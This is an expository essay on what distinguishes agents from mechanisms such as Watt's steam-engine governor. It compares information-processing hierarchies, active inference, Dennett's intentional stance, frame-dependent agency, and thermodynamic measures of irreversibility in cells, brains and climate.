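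Carroll's example is again cream and coffee. A few words describe the cup when the cream sits on top or has mixed in completely. Halfway through, the swirls need a much longer description, and a compressed photograph of them makes a larger file. Entropy rises throughout, while this kind of complexity rises and then falls. The example shows that complexity can appear without memory or purpose, so anyone interested in the origin of agents has good reason to study hurricanes. Carroll doesn't call hurricanes agents, and the example doesn't justify doing so. He regards his difference with Krakauer as mainly one of emphasis.

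### Does a governor keep a record?

Suppose an engine's speed is equally likely to be in any of four bands, and the angle of its governor's arms always shows which one. The angle then carries 2 bits of information about the speed. It is also a physical state inside the machine, and it controls the valve. If mutual information were enough for a system to encode its world, the governor would qualify.

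A mechanic could easily make a steam engine with a governor meet a storage requirement. An ordinary governor seems to fail it, because the arms soon follow any change in speed and the earlier reading is lost. But the rising arms could push a pointer up a scale and leave it at the highest speed reached, and a second linkage could let the pointer limit the steam from then on. The engine would then keep a record of its highest speed and run more slowly because of it. A bacterium would also meet a requirement of brief storage, since it can't detect that sugar is increasing without some trace of how much there was a moment ago.

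A bacterium's longest-lasting record is its genome. The engine's counterpart is the lengths of the governor's arms and linkage, which reflect what the builder knew about the right speed for the mill. If inherited structure counts as the bacterium's record, it is hard to see why built structure shouldn't count as the engine's, especially for Krakauer, who accepts both built and evolved machines. He names steam engines among the purposeful machines from which complexity science grew. His criterion separates engines from hurricanes much better than it separates organisms from engines.

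Requiring a system to improve its own map would exclude Watt's governor, whose response to surges does not change with experience. It would also exclude simple organisms with fixed responses, as does Milburn and Shrapnel's requirement of a learning machine. Counting improvements made over generations would include these organisms, but it would also include the governor, since engineers revise its design.

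The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace announced his theory of natural selection in the 1858 essay *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*, where he wrote that the principle's action is "exactly like that of the centrifugal governor of the steam engine". He meant that selection removes a badly balanced variety before the imbalance can become large, much as the governor corrects a change in speed almost before anyone notices it. The comparison fits when selection keeps a species as it is, but it fits less well when selection favours something new, because selection then leaves a lasting change in the survivors' genomes, while a surge in speed leaves the governor unchanged.

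### Ranking systems by how they process information

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a requirement that falls between storage and learning. They sort systems into three classes by how the output R depends on the input I, with ε standing for random noise:

- **Class I** systems react without memory: R(t) = α(t)·I(t) + ε(t). The gain α may vary over time, but not because of the input.
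- **Class II** systems have memory but follow a fixed rule, T: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
- **Class III** systems change their own rule according to their past output: Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ).

Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class doesn't make something an agent. They distinguish the adaptation of these systems from learning, which involves a goal or reward.

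The simulations used one system from each class. The Class I system was a "thermostatic switch" that alternates between two gains. The Class II system was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The Class III system was a memristor that also adjusts the strength and baseline of its input according to slow averages of its own activity, roughly as biological receptors do.

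Kagan and colleagues ran three tests on each system. In the first, they used a regular wave as input and plotted the output against it. A loop in this plot indicates memory, and a drifting loop indicates adaptation. In the second, they raised the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the gain in overlapping four-second windows. The third measured how far the output lagged behind an input that switched abruptly between positive and negative.

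| Test | Switch | Memristor | Adaptive memristor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output plotted against input | Two fixed lines | Loop that retraces itself | Loop that drifts |
| Gain as the input speeds up | Constant | Settles to a constant | Rises markedly |
| Lag | None | Small and constant | Grows steadily |

The tests clearly distinguish the three simulated devices, but each device was built to have the feature being tested, and none was an organism. The switch is also an unusual thermostat, because it is flipped by a clock rather than by the temperature.

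The governor's class is uncertain. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. Watt's governor probably belongs in Class II, because its heavy balls take time to move, so their position depends partly on earlier speeds. *E. coli* probably reaches Class III, because its receptors adjust their sensitivity according to their own recent activity. The hierarchy would then exclude the governor but not the bacterium, which was not possible using storage or learning as the criterion.

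However, the line between Classes II and III depends on what we count as an internal state. The memristor's resistance changes with use, but Kagan and colleagues say that its rule stays fixed because the resistance follows from an internal state. The adaptive memristor's strength and baseline settings also change, according to equations with fixed constants. If we count those settings as internal states, then by the same reasoning the adaptive memristor follows one fixed rule and moves from Class III to Class II.

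Ordinary wear causes the opposite problem. Each time a governor moves its valve, the linkage joints wear slightly, which changes how the valve responds to the same speed later. Past output has therefore changed the rule, as the Class III equations require, and a long enough test would show the gain drifting. To exclude the worn governor, the definition would have to require that the changes tend to improve the response, but the equations don't define what counts as an improvement.

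## Agency as a way of describing a system

Whether a worn governor has changed its own rule depends on which of its properties we treat as fixed. Some philosophers and computer scientists think every proposed mark of agency depends on such a choice. On their view, "agent" is a label for systems that are worth describing in a certain way. The idea owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He says we take the physical stance when we predict what a thing will do from its construction and the laws of physics. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true.

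An as-if description treats a system as believing or wanting things and leaves open whether it does. The test is whether the description is useful. If being an agent amounts only to being usefully described this way, there need not be any physical quantity that bacteria have and steam engines lack.

### Van Gelder's governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to attack the view that thinking is computation. He compared the governor with an imaginary computational one, which would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and then move the valve. Watt's governor does the same job without separate steps. The engine's speed and the angle of the governor's arms continuously influence each other, and van Gelder denied that the angle represents the speed. He thought brains might work in a similar way. In a 1998 article he divided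 this "dynamical hypothesis" into a claim about what cognitive agents are and a claim about how we can understand them, and left both to further research.

*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people hesitate to call the angle a representation mainly because all the parts of a governor act on one another by force. That is a poor reason, since the parts of a computer also act on one another physically. Van Gelder makes a stronger case that equations of motion are enough to explain the governor. That doesn't make every other description wrong, and Baltieri and colleagues later showed how easily one can describe the governor in terms of beliefs and predictions.

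### The free energy principle

They took their terms from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a theory of the brain and then extended to other systems. Under this principle, anything that persists keeps returning to a limited range of conditions. A person's body temperature, for example, stays near 37°C. We can describe the person as predicting that temperature and as shivering or putting on a coat to make the prediction come true. Active inference is this combination of predicting one's inputs and acting to bring them about.

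The principle's "free energy" is a statistical quantity, and differs from the energy available to do work. It starts from surprise, −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of sensing s. Suppose a certain kind of bacterium detects sugar 90 per cent of the time. Detecting sugar then carries a surprise of 0.15 bits, and detecting none carries 3.3 bits. Calculating surprise exactly would usually mean considering every possible outside cause of the signal, so the theory uses a quantity that can never be lower than the surprise:

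F = D[q(η) ‖ p(η|s)] − ln p(s).

Here η stands for conditions outside the system, q(η) is the system's estimate of them, and p(η|s) is the best estimate anyone could make from the signal. D measures how far apart the two estimates are and is zero when they agree. The system can therefore lower F by improving its estimate, which the theory calls perception, or by acting so that it receives a less surprising signal.

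*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) lists two of the principle's usual assumptions: the system and its surroundings follow an equation of motion with random disturbances, and they have a non-equilibrium steady state, in which the probability of each state stays constant although the system is out of equilibrium. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) drops the steady-state assumption by working with whole histories instead of momentary states.

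They still need a boundary, which they define by dividing the variables into four groups. External variables belong to the surroundings and internal ones to the system. Sensory variables carry influence inward and active variables carry it outward. External and internal variables never affect each other directly. The sensory and active variables together form a *Markov blanket*, so once you know their history, you learn nothing more about the external variables from the internal ones. In a cell, the sensory variables might describe the surface membrane and the active ones the protein filaments beneath it. For the governor, one could take the spindle's speed as sensory, the valve as active, the arms as internal and the load as external. The load can affect the arms only by changing the spindle's speed.

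Each history of the blanket corresponds to a most likely internal history and a set of probabilities for what happened outside. If different blanket histories produce different internal ones, an observer can work out those probabilities from the internal history and treat it as an estimate of what happened outside. Friston and colleagues say only that it "looks as if" the interior is making inferences, because nobody can observe the interior without breaching the blanket.

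### From the governor's equations to its predictions

Baltieri and colleagues begin with a standard pair of equations for the governor and engine:

ψ̈ = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) ψ̇

I ω̇ = k cos ψ − G.

A dot over a symbol means its rate of change. The first equation describes the arms, which hang at an angle ψ from the vertical. Their acceleration depends on the spinning that throws them outward, the gravity that pulls them back, and friction. Here ω is the engine's speed, n is the gear ratio between flywheel and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms, m is the mass of a ball, and b is the amount of friction. The second equation describes the flywheel, which has inertia I. Steam drives it with a torque (turning force) of k cos ψ, which falls as the arms rise and close the valve, and the load G holds it back.

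At equilibrium nothing accelerates, which gives

cos ψ₀ = G/k and (nω₀)² = g/(l cos ψ₀).

If the arms are half a metre long and the load is half of k, the arms settle at 60 degrees and the spindle turns at about 60 revolutions per minute. If the load then rises by 10 per cent, the arms settle at 56.6 degrees and the spindle slows to 57 revolutions per minute.

For small departures from equilibrium, the engine's equation reduces to

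Δω̇ = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ Δψ,

where Δ marks the departure. If the arms are too high, the engine slows down. Baltieri and colleagues recover this equation from active inference as follows:

1. They give the governor a *generative model*, a set of assumptions about what causes its inputs. The input is the arm angle, ψ = x + z, where x is a hidden state of the engine and z is noise. The hidden state tends to return to ψ₀ at a rate α, apart from disturbances w, so x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w.
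2. They write the free energy of this model, with μ as the governor's estimate of x:

   F ≈ ½[π_z(ψ − μ)² + π_w(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))² − ln(π_z π_w)].

The first squared term is the error in predicting the angle, and the second is the error in predicting how the hidden state moves. The weights π_z and π_w, called precisions, are larger when the corresponding noise is smaller. The estimate μ and the action a change in whichever direction lowers F. If α is assumed to be very large, the estimate goes to ψ₀ almost at once, whatever the input, and only action can reduce the remaining error. If action is also assumed to change the angle at a constant rate, set to sin ψ₀, and π_z is set to k/I, the rule for action becomes ȧ = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ (ψ − ψ₀), which has the same form as the engine's equation.

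The derivation is correct, but it shows less than one might expect. Baltieri and colleagues chose the constants in the last step to make the two equations match. They introduce the action as the opening of the valve but recover an equation for the engine's speed, and they don't derive the motion of the arms. The governor's "expectation" is also peculiar, because it is in effect whatever angle the load will make the governor settle at. Since cos ψ₀ equals G/k, a 10 per cent heavier load changes the expected angle from 60 to 56.6 degrees.

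Baltieri and colleagues call it a category mistake to look for the generative model inside a governor, since terms such as z and w express an observer's uncertainty, and they don't claim to have found beliefs there. They compare the mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before repelling it. They also say that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as the environment it controls.

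### What the exercise says about agency

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the framework may explain little about agency, since virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error. Friston and colleagues cite a theorem that helps explain why. For any behaviour and any set of preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal. Anyone free to choose the beliefs can therefore describe a bacterium, an engine or a falling stone as rational. *A Matter of Time* adds that such formalisms can't by themselves identify which systems produce their own boundaries and constraints.

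The other lesson is that active inference is a modelling tool. It is useful for connecting control engineering, neuroscience and statistical physics, but we shouldn't expect it to distinguish agents from other systems, just as we don't expect calculus to distinguish birds from planets. This seems the better reading of the mathematics, and it implies that a successful active inference model of a bacterium is not evidence that the bacterium is an agent.

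*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) tries to recover a distinction by separating *being* a model from *having* one. An observer can treat the governor as a model of its engine, but a brain may contain a model that it uses to make predictions. We have reason to say that a system has a model if saying so leads to new, testable predictions. For example, someone with a model of their kitchen should be able to cross the room in the dark. By contrast, if the governor's spindle comes loose from the engine, its arms simply drop and the valve opens.

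### What the governor does to the engine

A more ordinary causal analysis raises doubts about whether the governor's goal is to keep the engine's speed constant, as people usually assume. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) explains why Watt's governor, one of Maxwell's "moderators", has to let the speed vary somewhat. The height of the balls determines how much steam enters, so the governor can admit more steam only if the engine runs slower. At equilibrium, the speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the load.

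According to Weinberger, the governor reliably matches the supply of steam to the load. He compares it to a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. The water rises until the outflow equals the inflow. If you widen the drain, the water settles at a lower level, but the outflow returns to its earlier rate. The engine's speed is like the depth of the water. It has to be free to change for the long-term match to hold, and holding it fixed would destroy the control.

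The "desired speed" in textbook treatments doesn't correspond to anything inside Watt's governor. A car's cruise control, however, has to keep track of its target somehow, because it adds up past departures from the chosen speed and keeps correcting until the car is back at that speed. Someone who describes the governor as wanting 60 revolutions per minute will expect the spindle to return to 60 after the load increases, and will be wrong by about 3 revolutions per minute, whereas the same kind of prediction about a cruise control would be right. Describing a system as if it had a goal can therefore be shown to be wrong, as long as we state the goal before looking at the result.

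### Grading things within the principle

Friston and colleagues accept that the principle covers far more than agents, and sort things (which they call "particles") by three distinctions. Active particles, unlike inert ones, have active variables. Conservative particles are large enough for random disturbances to average out, unlike dissipative ones. A conservative particle is "strange" if its actions affect its interior only through what it senses. We can interpret a strange particle as inferring its own actions as well as the outside world, and Friston and colleagues suggest that this kind may suit the behaviour of agents. Their example is a fish that looks to us as if it is searching for food. On their description, the fish believes that it is carried through the water in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth.

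The governor is active, and it is conservative because it is made of heavy iron. Whether it is strange depends on how we model the linkage. If the valve follows the arms without pushing back on them, the valve affects the arms only through the engine's speed, and the governor seems to have the structure of a strange particle. If the valve does push back, the governor is ordinary. In Baltieri and colleagues' equations, the arms and valve move together and the valve has no variable of its own, so it is unclear what the governor's interior is. Since the governor could be in the highest class or perhaps in none, depending on the stiffness of a rod, the classification is unlikely to explain why fish are agents.

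Friston and colleagues say that a thermostat shows only a trivial form of sentience, and that particles differ in how far ahead they plan. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) puts more weight on planning. It distinguishes "mere" active inference, such as that of two pendulums falling into step, from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system selects actions by their expected future free energy, as simulated bacteria do when they learn to swim toward food. The adaptive kind probably excludes the governor, which doesn't compare possible futures, but could include a chess computer. The paper also discusses the objection that the mathematics of the free energy principle doesn't allow for interactional asymmetry, the agent's role as the active side of an interaction, but considers it too early to conclude that the principle and this asymmetry are incompatible.

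### Agency relative to a frame

If the verdict on a governor changes with the way we model its linkage, perhaps agency always depends on such choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues for this by going through the four parts of its definition of an agent:

- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Likewise, we can draw the boundary around Watt's governor alone or around the whole engine.
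- **Source of action.** A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't seem to be the source of its fall, while a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats. But the test in *Discovering Agents* can give different answers for the same system, depending on which variables we include in the causal model.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour at all is consistent with a reward that is always zero, so behaviour alone never determines the goal.
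- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. It isn't if only a change in the rule counts.

Since all four parts depend on a frame, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency does too. They offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

The argument is convincing that agency depends on the frame, but less convincing that the choice of frame is arbitrary. A ship's speed depends on whether we measure it against the water or the seabed, yet each choice gives a definite answer, and a navigator may have good reasons to prefer one. Someone who defends self-maintenance could say the same about boundaries. We can count the stick as part of the person, but the person's body repairs the hand and not the stick. Abel and colleagues themselves ask how to choose a frame, and one of their suggestions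 is to prefer whichever best predicts or explains the system's behaviour.

### Testing one description against another

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned that suggestion into a calculation. They start from three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it is cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room at the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, such as the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

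In their experiments, a triangle moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. A "device" chooses each move according to what is in front of it and which way it last moved, which gives 24 possible situations. An "agent" has one of the balloons as its goal and takes a shortest route to it, with occasional mistakes. Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability of the observed moves under the whole range of devices, M_d, and under the whole range of agents, M_g. If the two descriptions start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

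P(agent | moves) = M_g/(M_g + M_d).

The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better description. A difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
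| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |
| Changes goal halfway, if agents may do so | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents may not change goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the moves are about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The 66-step route is far from optimal, but a reactive device would be even less likely to reach that balloon, so inefficiency doesn't rule out agency.

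The last two rows support Abel and colleagues, because the same path counts as an agent's or a device's depending on which hypotheses the observer allows. But the evidence can still favour one set of hypotheses over another. Here, the hypothesis that agents can change goals predicts the path far better than the hypothesis that they can't.

The observer's background assumptions are harder to test. Orseau and colleagues consider counting every computer program as a possible device. Some of those programs plan routes toward goals, so the device description of an agent never needs to be longer than the agent description plus a planning program. This limits how strong the evidence for agency can get, however long we watch. If we penalise devices for the time they take to compute but don't penalise agents for the time they take to plan, almost everything may look like an agent. They propose to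 correct for this by giving complicated goals a lower starting probability. They accept that the result is subjective because it depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power.

They didn't test a governor, but Weinberger's analysis suggests how one would do. Over a long run with changing loads, predictions based on the goal "keep the spindle at 60 revolutions per minute" would have steady errors that a simple mechanical rule would avoid. "Match the steam to the load" would be a better goal, but it doesn't predict the speed at which the engine settles, while the mechanical rule predicts both the steam supply and the speed. A governor is therefore probably a device by this test, though someone who knew nothing about its mechanism might find a description in terms of goals more useful.

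The method needs only a record of inputs and outputs. Its triangle exists only in a simulation and has no fuel, temperature or entropy, yet it can pass as an agent. Anyone who thinks agency is a matter of useful description would take this as confirmation that thermodynamics is irrelevant to agency. Someone who follows Barandiaran and colleagues would answer that the test detects only behaviour that looks like an agent's. It would give the same score to a bacterium and to a battery-powered toy that copied its every turn, although only the bacterium would be looking for something it needs.

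## Whether irreversibility separates agents from engines

A bacterium and a battery-powered toy that copies the bacterium's turns are both irreversible. Irreversibility can distinguish them only if its amount or pattern differs between them. Physicists can now estimate irreversibility from recordings of cells and even brains. Two claims need separate tests: that irreversibility, perhaps of some special kind, is enough to make a system an agent, and that nothing can be an agent without it.

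### Counting jumps in both directions

We can often describe a small system as jumping among a few states, such as the successive shapes of a molecular motor (a protein that burns chemical fuel to move). Let pᵢ be the probability of finding the system in state i, and wᵢⱼ the rate at which it jumps from i to j. In a steady state, the entropy production per second is

σ = k Σ (pᵢwᵢⱼ − pⱼwⱼᵢ) ln(pᵢwᵢⱼ / pⱼwⱼᵢ),

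where the sum includes each pair of states once. The first bracket is the net traffic between two states, and the logarithm measures how lopsided that traffic is. If jumps from i to j are exactly as common as jumps from j to i for every pair, the total is zero and the system obeys what physicists call detailed balance. Systems at equilibrium do. A steady system that breaks detailed balance must have something driving it.

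Suppose three states form a ring, and the system jumps forward at a rate of 2 per second and back at a rate of 1. It spends a third of its time in each state, so each of the three links carries 2/3 of a jump per second forward and 1/3 back:

σ = 3 × (2/3 − 1/3) × k ln 2 = k ln 2 ≈ 0.69 k per second.

That is one bit per second. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (Gnesotto, Mura and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for a motor that steps along a track, and it yields the same value for the same two rates. Only the rates enter the calculation, so the answer would also be the same if the states were stages of a reaction inside a microbe looking for food.

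An experimenter who doesn't know the rates can estimate the irreversibility by comparing a recording with the same recording played backward. Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues (2020), in *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, use the formula

D = Σ Pᵢⱼ log₂(Pᵢⱼ/Pⱼᵢ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of all steps in the recording that go from i to j. If a recording of the ring contains 3,000 jumps, about 2,000 will go forward and 1,000 back. This gives D = 1/3 bit per jump. The ring makes three jumps per second, which brings us back to one bit per second.

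The estimate depends on what the recording includes. If a microscope can't distinguish two of the ring's three states, the recording shows the system alternating between "state 1" and "somewhere else", which looks the same forwards and backwards. The estimate then falls to zero, although the ring dissipates as much as before. *Identification and quantification of irreversibility in stochastic systems* warns that partial observation can hide net flows in general. Because coarse-graining can only lower the estimate, a clearly positive result shows that the system is out of equilibrium, but the system may also be out of equilibrium when the result is zero.

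### Flagella, cilia and brains

Battle, Broedersz and colleagues (2016), in *Broken detailed balance at mesoscopic scales in active biological systems*, looked for such one-way traffic in videos of flagella and cilia, the hair-like structures that some cells use to swim or sense. According to Gnesotto and colleagues, the team filmed flagella isolated from the alga *Chlamydomonas*. They described each flagellum's shape by the strengths of its three simplest bending patterns, divided the range of possible shapes into boxes and counted the moves between neighbouring boxes. The shapes circulated in one direction. The angle and curvature of primary cilia, sensory hairs on kidney cells, also circulated significantly, which was less predictable because these cilia appear to jiggle at random.

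This is good evidence that something in the cell drives the cilium, which nobody could tell by looking. But the flagella had been detached from the algae, so they had no goal to swim toward. Their beat was still irreversible, as a piston's stroke is, so irreversibility alone doesn't separate agents from engines.

Wan and Goldstein (2018), in *Time Irreversibility and Criticality in the Motility of a Flagellate Microorganism*, measured irreversibility in what an organism does, not only in its chemistry. They studied a whole alga with eight flagella, which swims forward in runs, stops for long periods, and sometimes reverses its beat in a sudden "shock". They treated these gaits as states and found that the alga cycles among them in a preferred order. A washing machine also goes through its cycle in a preferred order, and the measurement doesn't show that the order serves the alga.

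Lynn and colleagues analysed brain scans of 590 healthy adults at rest and during seven tasks. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The team divided the cortex into 100 regions, sorted the patterns of activity across them into eight states, and calculated D. At rest, the brain came close to detailed balance. In a task that required moving parts of the body on cue, D was 20 times as high as at rest. Across tasks, each physical response added about 0.07 bits.

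Physical movement doesn't fully explain the irreversibility of brain activity. People made responses equally often in the easy and hard versions of a memory task, but the measured irreversibility was twice as high in the hard version. The net flows vanished when the researchers shuffled the order of the scans, as they should if the flows reflect a direction in time. A later paper, *Large-scale cortical functional networks are organized in structured cycles*, reports that earlier studies had linked broken detailed balance to the level of consciousness and to mental effort, and finds that it also increases with age.

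The twentyfold rise was in how strongly the large-scale pattern of brain activity differed from the same pattern run backward in time, not in the brain's heat. A brain uses about 20 watts, and it can't use 400 watts whenever its owner moves a finger. Lynn and colleagues make this distinction themselves. Their figure is a lower bound on physical entropy production, calculated from a very coarse description of brain activity.

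That seems to be a useful measure of how hard a brain is working, but a poor measure of agency. A person lying still in a scanner planning dinner is no less an agent than one tapping a finger, and people don't become more agentic each year as their brain rhythms become less reversible. Lynn and colleagues also simulated 100 magnetic spins that influenced one another with random strengths, usually different in each direction. At low temperatures, this model produced the same kind of loops as the brain, although nothing in it had a task.

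The climate also breaks detailed balance, because it takes in light from a hot Sun and radiates heat to cold space. Weiss, Fox-Kemper and colleagues (2019, *Nonequilibrium oscillations, probability angular momentum, and the climate system*) studied El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, by plotting the sea's surface temperature against the depth of its warm layer. They found that the plotted path tends to rotate in one direction. They found the same in the Madden–Julian oscillation, a shifting pattern of tropical cloud and rain. Anyone who treated such rotation in the brain as a sign of agency would have to explain why rotation in the Pacific is not also a sign of agency.

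### Power per kilogram

Perhaps agents stand out by how fast they use energy. The table gives rounded power figures for three systems. Almost all of this power ends up as heat, so it is a rough guide to dissipation.

| | Power | Mass | Power per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 2.0 × 10³⁰ kg | 0.0002 W |
| Human body at rest | 100 W | 70 kg | 1.4 W |
| Car engine at full power | 100,000 W | 150 kg | 670 W |

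Neither total power nor power per kilogram separates agents from other systems. The Sun has far more total power than a person or a car engine. Per kilogram, a person gives off about 7,000 times as much power as the Sun, but a car engine delivers nearly 500 times as much as a person, even without counting the heat it loses through its exhaust and radiator. A defender of irreversibility therefore needs to say something about what the dissipation does.

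### Dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England has made the most ambitious attempt to do so. His starting point is an inequality that Gnesotto and colleagues present for any change from one large-scale condition, I, to another, II. With entropy in units of k,

total entropy increase ≥ ln[π(I→II)/π(II→I)],

where π(I→II) is the probability that I turns into II in a given time, and π(II→I) is the probability of the reverse. If a change is a million times more likely than its reversal, it must produce at least ln 10⁶, or about 13.8 k, of entropy. Let I be a dish with one bacterium and II the same dish with two. The chance that two bacteria merge back into one and return their food is absurdly small, so reproduction has a minimum cost in entropy. England estimated in 2013 that an *E. coli* cell gives off less than six times the heat that this minimum requires.

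He then proposed that driven matter can come to fit whatever drives it, an idea he calls dissipative adaptation. For example, a cluster of particles in a warm fluid keeps rearranging itself under light of one colour. If it absorbs a lot of light during a rearrangement and gives the energy off as heat, that change is hard to undo, because undoing it would mean gathering the heat back up. Over time, the cluster may therefore accumulate such changes and end up in a form that looks suited to absorbing that colour. This is the best argument for giving irreversibility a larger role, because it suggests how matter could acquire something like an adaptation before reproduction makes natural selection possible.

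However, a process can easily satisfy the inequality without building anything, as a bursting boiler does. The inequality only requires that changes that are hard to reverse dissipate energy. The tendency toward forms that absorb well also isn't universal, because a cluster may never reach such a form if the route there is too difficult.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* objects that such physical accounts leave out an organisation that uses its dissipation to preserve the conditions for its own persistence. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, adds that dissipative adaptation doesn't specify which of a system's internal distinctions matter to the system. In his toy example, two learners receive two bits in each of eight rounds, only one of which shows the right action. One learner stores the relevant bit and the other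 stores the irrelevant one. Djordjevic assigns both the same minimum dissipation, 16 kT ln 2, but the first gains one useful bit and the second gains none.

England could fairly answer that he set out to explain how lifelike order arises, not to define agents. A theory can be right about the origin of adaptation and still apply to many things that aren't agents, so a definition of agents has to come from elsewhere.

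### An engine with a loose valve

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, by Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), looks for an asymmetry in prediction instead of in heat. Let S be a system's present state, A its action and S′ the state that follows. Hafez and colleagues count a system as an agent if it meets three conditions:

- **Choice:** H(A|S) > 0. The state doesn't fully determine the action.
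- **Effect:** I(A;S′|S) > 0. Knowing the action helps to predict what follows, even for someone who knows the state.
- **Predictive asymmetry:** ΔH = H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′) is not zero. Predicting the outcome from the state and action is harder or easier than working backward from the outcome.

The baseline is a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Its motion can be chaotic, but it has no actions to choose. Across 600 simulations, ΔH averaged about a millionth of a bit. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose controllers had learned by trial and error, it was −0.56 bits. The contrast looks like a physical difference between passive and active systems.

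In a steady state, the third condition appears to add nothing to the first. Both terms in ΔH contain the same joint uncertainty, which cancels and leaves ΔH = H(S′) − H(S,A). In a steady state S′ is as uncertain as S, so ΔH reduces to −H(A|S). ΔH also fails to detect thermodynamic irreversibility. After any jump of the three-state ring, there are 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the next state and the same amount about the previous one. The ring's ΔH is therefore zero, the same as for a frictionless pendulum, even though the ring dissipates energy continuously.

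Suppose a steam engine has a loose valve that rattles between two openings at random, half the time in each, whatever the engine's speed. Knowing the engine's state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the valve's position, so the engine has "choice". The wider opening makes the engine go faster, so the choice has an "effect". In a steady state, ΔH is −1 bit.

| System | Runs irreversibly | Choice | Effect | ΔH |
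|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum without friction | No | No | No | About 0 |
| Three-state ring | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Engine with a tight governor | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Engine with a loose valve | Yes | Yes | Yes | −1 bit |
| HalfCheetah | Simulation only | Yes | Yes | −0.56 |

Under this criterion, the loose valve makes the engine an agent, and a mechanic who connects the valve firmly to a governor stops it from being one, which is the wrong way round. The same problem arises with language models, which Hafez and colleagues credit with choice because they pick their words partly at random. A model that always picked its most likely word would no longer count as an agent, even if its answers improved.

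Hafez and colleagues also describe agency in words, as the capacity to act on predictions. That description would exclude the loose valve, because the engine predicts nothing, but none of the three conditions tests for that capacity. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) identifies a related mistake. If we mistake structure imposed from outside for the system's own choice, a measure of the system's control over its future can come out too high. For example, if the rattle comes from vibration in the mill floor, we shouldn't credit it to the engine. The correction is sensible, but applying it requires knowing where the variation comes from and whether the system selects it, and the size of ΔH doesn't show either.

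*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* counts irreversibility mainly against a system. It defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system does per nat of information it irreversibly processes (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It subtracts what would have happened anyway if the system's boundary had stayed passive, then uses a mathematical filter to pick out the work that counts toward a chosen goal.

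If we take the goal to be turning a millstone and count all of the engine's entropy production as processed information, the earlier engine's 100 J per cycle comes to about 1.8 × 10⁻²¹ J per nat. The metal bar scores zero, so it correctly ranks below the engine. A loose valve that wastes steam would lower the engine's score, but not to zero, and the ideal engine, which produces no entropy, would have an infinite score. The ratio has no threshold that separates agents from engines, and someone outside the engine chose the goal. The ratio makes sense as a measure of how efficiently a system does a given job, but it gives higher scores to less irreversible systems, so it doesn't support the view that irreversibility makes an agent.

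### The participation criterion

A different complaint about thermodynamic theories is that purpose makes no difference in them. In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami propose a participation criterion, which requires that measurement can in principle distinguish behaviour directed at an end from behaviour that isn't. They also require that the difference not rest on bodily processes that already have a complete explanation of their own. When a man climbs a hill because he wants to, finding the brain activity that moves his legs isn't enough, since that activity would explain the movement whether or not we mention what he wants.

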